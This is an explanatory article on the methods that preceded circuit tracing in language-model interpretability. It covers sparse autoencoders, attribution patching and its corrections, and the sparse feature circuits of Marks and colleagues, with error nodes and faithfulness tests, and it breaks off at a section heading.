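# Sparse feature circuits and transcoder circuits: the precursors of circuit tracing

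## What a feature-level circuit is and why MLP layers made it hard to find

Circuit tracing is a method for describing how a language model arrives at a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method produces a graph for a given prompt. The graph's nodes include the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's candidate outputs, with the features active on that prompt in between. A feature is a unit in a learned dictionary that responds to few inputs and often has a readable meaning. Other nodes represent whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Each edge is weighted by the direct linear effect of one node on another. For example, when the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph contains two main routes. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport"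 and raises the scores of several sports. The other starts at Jordan's name and raises the score of basketball while lowering that of football.

Circuit tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. Most of its parts were already in use by 2025. Researchers had spent the two years before building similar graphs, and they had the most trouble with one component of language models, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The reason lies in how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes information along.

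### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, layer $l$ computes, at every token position,

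$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. (The Pythia models, which appear in many of the early experiments, run the two parts side by side on $x_{\text{pre}}$.) The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written.

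This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix and writes to it through another. If an early layer writes through $W_O$ and a later one reads through $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ gives their direct connection, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The sum is exact, but the whole model is not linear in its input, because each term depends nonlinearly on earlier ones.

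Attention heads move information from one token position to another. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\big(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x\big).$$

An attention head's pattern $A$ determines how much the head moves to position $i$ from each position $j$, and it depends only on the head's QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$. What the head moves depends on its OV circuit, $W_O W_V$. All of the head's nonlinearity is in $A$. Holding the patterns fixed at their values on a given prompt therefore makes every head linear, and in a model with only attention layers, it makes the outputs a linear function of the tokens.

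The MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry of $W_{\text{in}}x$, and each entry of the resulting vector is a neuron. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero; GeLU is a smoother alternative. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

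Before each part reads from the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. The neighbouring weight matrices can absorb every step except the division. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number, which varies with the input but becomes a constant if we again fix it at its value on a given prompt.

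After the last layer an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum of written vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the logit of token $t$ is a sum as well:

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot \sum_k c_k = \sum_k u_t \cdot c_k,$$

with $u_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for that token and the normalisation held fixed. The term $u_t \cdot c_k$ is the direct contribution of component $k$. Reading off these terms is direct logit attribution. It misses every indirect route: a head that matters only because a later MLP reads its output can have a direct contribution near zero.

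### Why neurons and heads made poor units

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the nodes in a graph of a model's computation. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect training to align meaningful properties with single neurons. This reasoning doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

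Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads are even coarser units, and a single head can play unrelated roles in different texts.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can thus give each of many features its own direction, with some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look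 slightly active too. If features are rare, few are active together, so there is little interference.

They tested this by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In later toy experiments, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that more frequent features tend to get longer vectors, with most vectors either near full length or near zero.

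Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, but neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first input, the model predicts that case perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for the first two inputs, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. This led researchers to look for better units after training instead.

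Although MLP neurons are less suitable than learned features as units of a circuit, Ameisen and colleagues note that neurons can replace the features in their graphs and still give useful insights.

### Sparse autoencoders

In the autumn of 2023 two groups published much the same remedy. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, came first, in September, and Bricken and colleagues followed in October. Both trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of a finished language model. An SAE has one wide hidden layer. It takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few active hidden units. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

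$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1, \quad \text{averaged over the training data.}$$

Each row of the encoder $W_e$ is a direction, and the activation $f_i$ measures how strongly $x$ matches the $i$-th row. The $i$-th column of the decoder $W_d$, written $d_i$, is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

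Cunningham and colleagues made the SAE's encoder the transpose of its decoder, because they thought the direction that detects a feature should also define it. But Bricken and colleagues let the two matrices differ, and observed that the encoder directions of similar features tilt away from each other, which helps the SAE distinguish those features.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of their features responds to Arabic script, a role no single neuron fills. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Direct logit attribution, applied to the feature's decoder direction, identifies the tokens that make up Arabic characters. Removing the feature made the model worse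 at predicting Arabic text.

Cunningham and colleagues studied deeper models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, chiefly at the residual stream. Their features scored well above neurons and other baselines when a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict the feature's activity. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared by the final layer. That may reflect the scoring method as much as the features, because late features are often easiest to understand by their effect on the output, which the scoring model wasn't given. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still defines SAEs by the same encoder and decoder.

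### Two questions about a circuit

The word "circuit" came from work on vision models. According to Ameisen and colleagues, it first meant a subgraph of a network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Later authors used it more loosely for almost any subgraph of components with edge strengths from some measurement. In a feature-level circuit, the nodes are dictionary features at particular token positions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) add nodes for SAE errors and look for the small part of this graph that accounts for a behaviour.

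Such a graph shows which features matter for an output and, through its edges, how one feature produces another. The first is much easier to establish. Activation patching sets a feature to another value, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes, which requires no knowledge of what happens in between. Edges are harder because, although an experiment can measure one feature's effect on another for a single prompt, an explanation should also show why the effect has that size and whether it would occur on other prompts.

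The second question hardly arises downstream of the features in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, because only linear maps and a normalisation separate the features from the logits. In a deeper model, the features also affect the logits through the next MLP, which is nonlinear.

### The obstacle in the MLP

Take a feature $i$ at the input of an MLP, with decoder direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, and a feature $j$ of another SAE at its output, with encoder direction $e_j$. Neuron $k$ reads the stream along its input weights $w_k$ and writes along its output weights $o_k$. Leaving biases and normalisation aside, feature $j$ receives

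$$z_j = \sum_k (e_j \cdot o_k)\;\sigma\big(f_i\,(w_k \cdot d_i) + r_k\big),$$

where $r_k$ is everything else that reaches neuron $k$ on this prompt. The effect of a small change in feature $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial f_i} = \sum_k (e_j \cdot o_k)(w_k \cdot d_i)\;\sigma'\big(f_i\,(w_k \cdot d_i) + r_k\big).$$

The two dot products come from the weights and are the same for every prompt, but the last factor varies. With ReLU, it is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, so which terms count depends on the rest of the prompt. As a result, no single number describes the connection between two features. Suppose only two neurons connect feature $i$ to feature $j$, with weight products of +1 and −1. Feature $i$ excites feature $j$ when only the first neuron is on, inhibits it when only the second is on, and has no net effect on it when both are on.

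In a real layer, the sum has far more than two terms. The residual stream of Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so at four neurons per dimension, the sum for one pair of features in one layer covers about 4,096 neurons. Few features seem to rely on only a handful of them. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and found that 4% of the features were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten. The remaining 92% were spread densely over the layer. If the two features are several layers apart, every MLP between them adds its own neurons, whose states depend on the outputs of earlier MLPs.

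Elhage and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2021. Their method of multiplying out the weights worked for attention when the attention patterns were held fixed, but not through the MLP's nonlinear activation function. They thought the clearest way forward was to interpret individual neurons, but they had had little success with that. SAEs provided interpretable units to use in place of neurons, but the computation between those units still passed through the nonlinear neurons.

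Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an example. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames, before the MLP, is important for some feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are prompts where the Polish surname feature is active but the later one isn't. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general figure, but it doesn't show how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

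Between 2023 and early 2025 researchers tried several ways around the obstacle, and developed the other parts that a feature-level circuit needs:

- 2023: attribution patching, a gradient estimate of how much each internal quantity matters to an output.
- 2024: sparse feature circuits, the graphs of SAE features and error nodes by Marks and colleagues.
- 2024: circuit analysis without patching in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello.
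- 2024: transcoders, sparse layers that imitate an MLP, in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues.
- 2024: linear computation graphs in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.
- 2024: dictionaries for attention layers, and circuits with frozen attention patterns.
- 2024: crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features span several layers.
- 2024: tests of dictionary features against a known circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name.
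- Early 2025: Jacobian sparse autoencoders, trained so that few features before an MLP affect each feature after it.

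## Estimating each feature's effect with attribution patching

The standard way to measure how much a feature matters to an output is activation patching. Other names for it are causal tracing and causal mediation analysis. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail, and a metric $m$ that turns the model's output into a single number. Marks and colleagues give the example of a clean prompt, "The teacher", and a patch prompt, "The teachers", with the metric $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and records the value of some internal quantity $a$ on each. A third run uses the clean prompt again but overwrites $a$ with its value from the patch prompt, and the model computes everything downstream of $a$ afresh. The change in the metric is the indirect effect of $a$:

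$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $a$ can be a whole residual stream vector, an attention head's output, a neuron or an SAE feature. In this example, a neuron with a large indirect effect strongly influences whether the model continues with "is" or "are". But the choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. A feature that takes the same value on both prompts has an indirect effect of zero, even if the model uses it to predict that a verb should come next.

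### The cost of patching one node at a time

Measuring each indirect effect takes a separate forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt). This is practical for a few dozen layers but not for small components such as neurons. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

There are more SAE features than neurons, but most are inactive at any one position. For Pythia-70M, which has only six layers, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs with 32,768 features each. Based on the averages they report, about 1,900 of these features are active at each token position. Testing each active feature separately would take almost 19,000 forward passes for a ten-token prompt, and millions for a few hundred such prompts.

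Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same problem. It treats the model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs, patches the edges one at a time, and removes those that barely affect the model's output on the task.

### A linear estimate

Neel Nanda proposed a much cheaper substitute in *Attribution Patching* (2023), which grew out of a project at Anthropic. Treat the metric as a function of $a$ alone, with the clean prompt fixed, and expand it to first order around the clean value:

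$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Subtracting $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides gives the estimate

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(m; a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes, one per prompt, compute the values of every $a$. One backward pass computes the gradient for every $a$ as it moves back through the network. Each estimate then requires only a subtraction and a dot product.

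Nanda estimated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. This makes it about 30,000 times faster. Nanda patched in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, which tests whether a component is enough to restore the right answer. The algebra is the same, except that the gradient comes from the corrupted run. He presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses and suggested checking the highest-scoring components with real patching.

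In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching with ACDC. They scored every edge between heads and MLPs by the absolute value of its estimated effect, averaged over prompt pairs, and kept the top $k$. The three tasks were indirect object identification, completing Python docstrings, and Greater-Than, which requires a model to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for each task by hand, so Syed and colleagues could count how many known edges each method recovered and how many other edges it included. Attribution patching had the best overall score on two of the tasks. On the third, ACDC scored higher when its metric was KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones.

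Attribution patching cannot use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence is zero on the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient and therefore every estimate is zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics, such as the difference between two logits. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another reason to prefer logits, which is that most patching effects are linear and additive in them, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

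Attribution patching's advantage over ACDC is odd, because it only approximates the effects that ACDC measures. Syed and colleagues compared the estimated and measured effects in the small docstring model and found only weak agreement ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which suggested to them that the estimates were about twice too large. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the benchmark, which relies on circuits that people found by hand. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect. They recommend running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than attribution patching alone.

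### Where the gradient misleads

The estimate goes wrong when the metric is nonlinear between the clean and patched values. For example, if $m(a) = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, the clean value is 0 and the patched value is 3, then the true effect is $m(3) - m(0) = 2$. But the gradient at $a = 0$ is 0, so attribution patching gives $0 \times 3 = 0$. If we swap the two prompts, the gradient is 1, so the estimate is −3, while the true effect is −2.

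Kramár and colleagues looked for such failures in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They concentrated on false negatives, which are important nodes that receive low scores. These do more damage than inflated scores, because researchers can catch an inflated score with activation patching but have little reason to patch a node that seems unimportant.

Many of the missed nodes were the queries and keys of attention heads. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, it is on a flat part of the softmax, where the gradient is almost zero, but patching a query or key can still change the weight a lot. The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

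Attribution patching missed other nodes because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a node raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues disrupt this cancellation with a procedure they call GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

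AtP\* is attribution patching with both changes. Kramár and colleagues compared it with plain attribution patching and several other shortcuts, such as patching random groups of nodes together. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects, including the passes used to confirm those effects by real patching. Plain attribution patching beat all the other shortcuts, and AtP\* improved on it. GradDrop helped less on sets of many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on such sets.

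Estimates of this kind can miss nodes that have large effects. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a statistical check, which patches random subsets of the low-scoring nodes and puts an upper bound on the largest effect that could still be among them. They tested the ranking of nodes but not how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones.

### Integrated gradients

A more general repair is to measure the gradient at several points between the two values and take the average. This is the method of integrated gradients. With $N$ steps, the estimate is

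$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(m; a) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha_k a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha_k)\, a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{k}{N}.$$

In the ReLU example, using ten steps means evaluating the gradient at 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and 0 at the three points below it. The average is 0.7, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$, close to the true value of 2.

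Marks and colleagues use this method with $N = 10$, but the formula they print omits the division by $N$. Taken literally, it would give 21 here. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the average correctly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The omission multiplies every estimate by ten, which would not change the ranking of features but could change which ones pass a fixed threshold.

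Integrated gradients take more compute than attribution patching. Each intermediate value of $a$ changes the downstream activations, so nodes in successive layers need separate runs, although all the features of one dictionary can share the same runs. The extra compute grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues could use integrated gradients because their models were small.

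### From neurons to SAE features

Little in the derivation changes when the nodes are SAE features. The activation vector equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $\epsilon$:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_d + \epsilon.$$

Because the error $\epsilon$ stays in the sum, the model's output remains exactly as it was. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a feature's activation is the gradient with respect to $x$ along the feature's decoder direction, so

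$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(m; f_i) = \big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\big(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i\big).$$

The same backward pass that scores neurons can therefore score the features of any dictionary. The estimates for the features and the error at one site add up to the estimate for the whole vector. True indirect effects need not add up, because the rest of the network is nonlinear.

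Many behaviours have no natural second prompt, so Marks and colleagues measure the effect of setting a node to zero on a single input, $m(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$. The linear estimate becomes $-f_i\,(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i)$, and the integrated version averages the gradient between the feature's actual activation and zero. Zero is a natural reference point for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most inputs. It is less natural for neurons and whole vectors, and Arora and colleagues warn that setting them to zero may produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Later components can also compensate for a removed node, which makes the node look less important than it was.

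Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact indirect effects on 30 prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" despite the clause in between. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated the effects of those in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so Marks and colleagues used that method for their circuits. One likely reason is that early nodes have more nonlinear layers after them. The layer 0 MLP also has only about five dictionary features active at a position, compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLPs, so patching one changes a large part of the vector, and a linear estimate is least reliable for large changes.

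### Later tests of plain gradients

Nanda had expected attribution patching to work well for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RelP* on eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. They also proposed a replacement, relevance patching (RelP), which takes the same amount of computation and uses nearly the same formula. RelP changes only the backward pass, treating both the divisor in layer normalisation and the factor by which an activation function such as GeLU scales its input as constants. The table gives correlations with true patching effects for five of the models, rounded to two decimal places, first for plain gradients and then for RelP.

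| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Plain gradients mostly gave adequate estimates for attention outputs. For MLP outputs, their estimates ranged from good to useless, and in GPT-2 Large they had almost no relation to the true effects. RelP corrected most of this error, but much less of it in Qwen2-7B.

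These figures are for whole layer outputs. Attribution patching is far more accurate for single SAE features. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested it on about 2,500 features from each of two residual stream dictionaries of GPT-2 Small, at layers 5 and 9, also on indirect object identification. The estimates from plain attribution patching correlated with the true effects at 0.9999 for layer 5 and 0.9996 for layer 9. The test did not cover the earliest layers, where Marks and colleagues had found the estimates inaccurate.

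Attribution patching can badly misestimate a single node's effect even when its estimates correlate highly with the true effects overall. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that detects repeated names and ranks seventh among the heads by true effect. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang trace most such errors to how the downstream network responds, and correct for this by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one more backward pass. The correction moved the head up to 12th. It would not help in the ReLU example, where the second derivative at the clean value is also zero.

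RelP estimates each feature's effect with a single backward pass, instead of the ten steps of integrated gradients. Using the Pythia-70M dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that circuits selected with RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as those selected with integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. RelP did slightly better than integrated gradients for SAEs on MLP outputs, but no better for SAEs on the residual stream.

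## Sparse feature circuits with error nodes

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to build whole circuits out of SAE features. The first version of their paper, from March 2024, studied Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. The version published in 2025 added Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers. The method takes a language model, a set of SAEs, a dataset of prompts and a metric. It returns a graph of features and errors, with every node and edge scored for its effect on the metric.

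### From activations to nodes

The SAEs for Pythia-70M cover the token embeddings and, in each layer, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. At each of these sites, Marks and colleagues replace the activation vector during the forward pass with the sum from the previous section, $\sum_i f_i d_i + b_d + \epsilon$, so that the computation runs through the feature activations and the errors. Each feature and each error becomes a node at each token position. An error node is much coarser than a feature node because it holds a whole 512-dimensional vector.

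Without the errors, the graph would describe a model that performs worse than the original. According to the paper's summary, the errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but omitting them can still raise the model's loss considerably. Replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58. The increase was at most 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.05 for an attention output.

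Marks and colleagues estimate each node's indirect effect with integrated gradients, average the estimates over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value. (The published version restores the missing division by $N$.)

### Gradients through the error term

The obvious way to program this gives every feature a score of zero. Write $x_{\text{up}}$ for the vector that enters the SAE and $x_{\text{down}}$ for the sum that goes on to the rest of the model. If the program computes the error as $x_{\text{up}} - \hat{x}$, then

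$$x_{\text{down}} = \hat{x} + (x_{\text{up}} - \hat{x}).$$

Raising $f_i$ slightly moves the first $\hat{x}$ along $d_i$ and the second equally far in the opposite direction, so the two changes cancel and the gradient with respect to $f_i$ is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore put a stop-gradient on the error, which makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. This gives the correct derivative of $x_{\text{down}}$ with respect to $f_i$, which is $d_i$.

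The stop-gradient causes a new problem for nodes in earlier layers. With the error constant, $x_{\text{down}}$ depends on $x_{\text{up}}$ only through $\hat{x}$, so the backward pass loses whatever the SAE fails to capture. An early node's gradient would pass through many SAEs and lose something at each. In the real model the two vectors are equal, so the gradient should cross the SAE unchanged. Marks and colleagues enforce this with a pass-through gradient, which overwrites the gradient at $x_{\text{up}}$ with the gradient at $x_{\text{down}}$:

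$$\nabla_{x_{\text{up}}} m \leftarrow \nabla_{x_{\text{down}}} m.$$

Features now get their own gradients, and earlier nodes get the gradients they would have had without any SAEs.

### Scoring the edges

An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ should measure how much $u$ affects the metric by acting directly on $d$. This is simple when no other node lies between the two, as with a residual stream feature and an MLP feature in the same layer. The score is then

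$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

From right to left, the factors are how much $u$ differs between the two prompts, how strongly $d$ responds to $u$, and how strongly the metric responds to $d$.

Between the residual stream after one layer and the residual stream after the next, there are three routes: straight along the stream, through the attention part, and through the MLP. The last two already have edges of their own. To avoid counting them again, the 2024 version subtracts a product of Jacobians (tables of partial derivatives) for every node $k$ in between:

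$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \Big(\nabla_u d - \sum_k \nabla_k d\;\nabla_u k\Big)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

For example, suppose raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 1 in total. Raising $u$ by 1 also raises one MLP feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises $d$ by 0.6. The route through the MLP then accounts for $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ of the increase in $d$, leaving 0.7 for the direct edge. If $u$ differs by 4 between the prompts and the metric rises by 0.5 per unit of $d$, the edge's score is $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 4 = 1.4$.

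The published version instead computes the direct part by putting stop-gradients on all the nodes in between, which holds them at their clean values. The two versions agree for Pythia, where attention and MLP run in parallel. In a model that runs attention before the MLP, a path through both would appear in two of the Jacobian products, so the first formula would subtract it twice.

An error node has 512 entries, so computing its full Jacobian to score an incoming edge would take 512 backward passes. But the edge's score requires only the product $\nabla_d m\,\nabla_u d$. Marks and colleagues compute $\nabla_d m$ first, hold it constant, and take the gradient of the single number $\nabla_d m \cdot d$ with respect to $u$. This takes two backward passes in all. They then drop edges whose average effect is below a second threshold, $T_E$.

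"Sparse Feature Circuits" averages feature effects differently depending on the data. When all prompts follow one template, each token position plays the same role in every prompt, so the paper treats the same feature at the third and fifth tokens as separate nodes and averages each node's effect over the prompts. For ordinary text, it first sums a feature's effects over all positions and then averages over the examples, so each feature appears in the graph once.

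### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit $C$ should reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model. To test this, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average over the dataset, taken separately at each token position, and record the average metric $m(C)$. They do the same for the full model $M$ and for the empty circuit $\emptyset$, in which every node is at its average. Faithfulness is

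$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit does as well as the model and 0 when it does no better than the averages alone. Completeness is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, $F(M \setminus C)$, and is ideally 0. A high value means the model can still do the task without the circuit, so the circuit is missing something.

Marks and colleagues ran these tests on subject-verb agreement, using prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. There were four sentence structures:

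- simple agreement: "The parents"
- agreement within a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers"
- agreement across a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like"
- agreement across a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars"

Marks and colleagues found the circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on another set with different words. Early layers mostly process particular words, so an early node found on one set is unlikely to matter on the other. They therefore measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards in Pythia, leaving out the first third of the network.

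In Pythia-70M, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits chosen in the same way needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. On completeness, removing a few nodes from the feature circuits destroyed performance on the task, whereas the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

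The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks from these numbers, because one error node has as many dimensions as 512 neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped the performance of any circuit, however many features it included. This fits the large rise in loss from replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction.

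The neurons were also a weak baseline, because Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, which there is no special reason to expect to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues later argued that circuits are sparse in the neuron basis too.

Raters found the features more interpretable than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. The features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might have given different scores.

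Average faithfulness can also hide large differences between prompts. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an online post with preliminary results, repeats the evaluation on Gemma 2 2B for agreement across a relative clause, and computes faithfulness separately for each prompt. When the full model barely prefers the right verb, the denominator of this ratio is close to zero and faithfulness takes extreme values. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83 over all prompts, but only 0.53 over the third of them on which the model was confident. Even within that third, the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. The post selects nodes with plain attribution patching, so its numbers don't carry over directly to the original circuits. Marks and colleagues also compute a ratio of averages instead of an average of ratios,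 so a few extreme prompts distort their results less.

### Agreement across a relative clause

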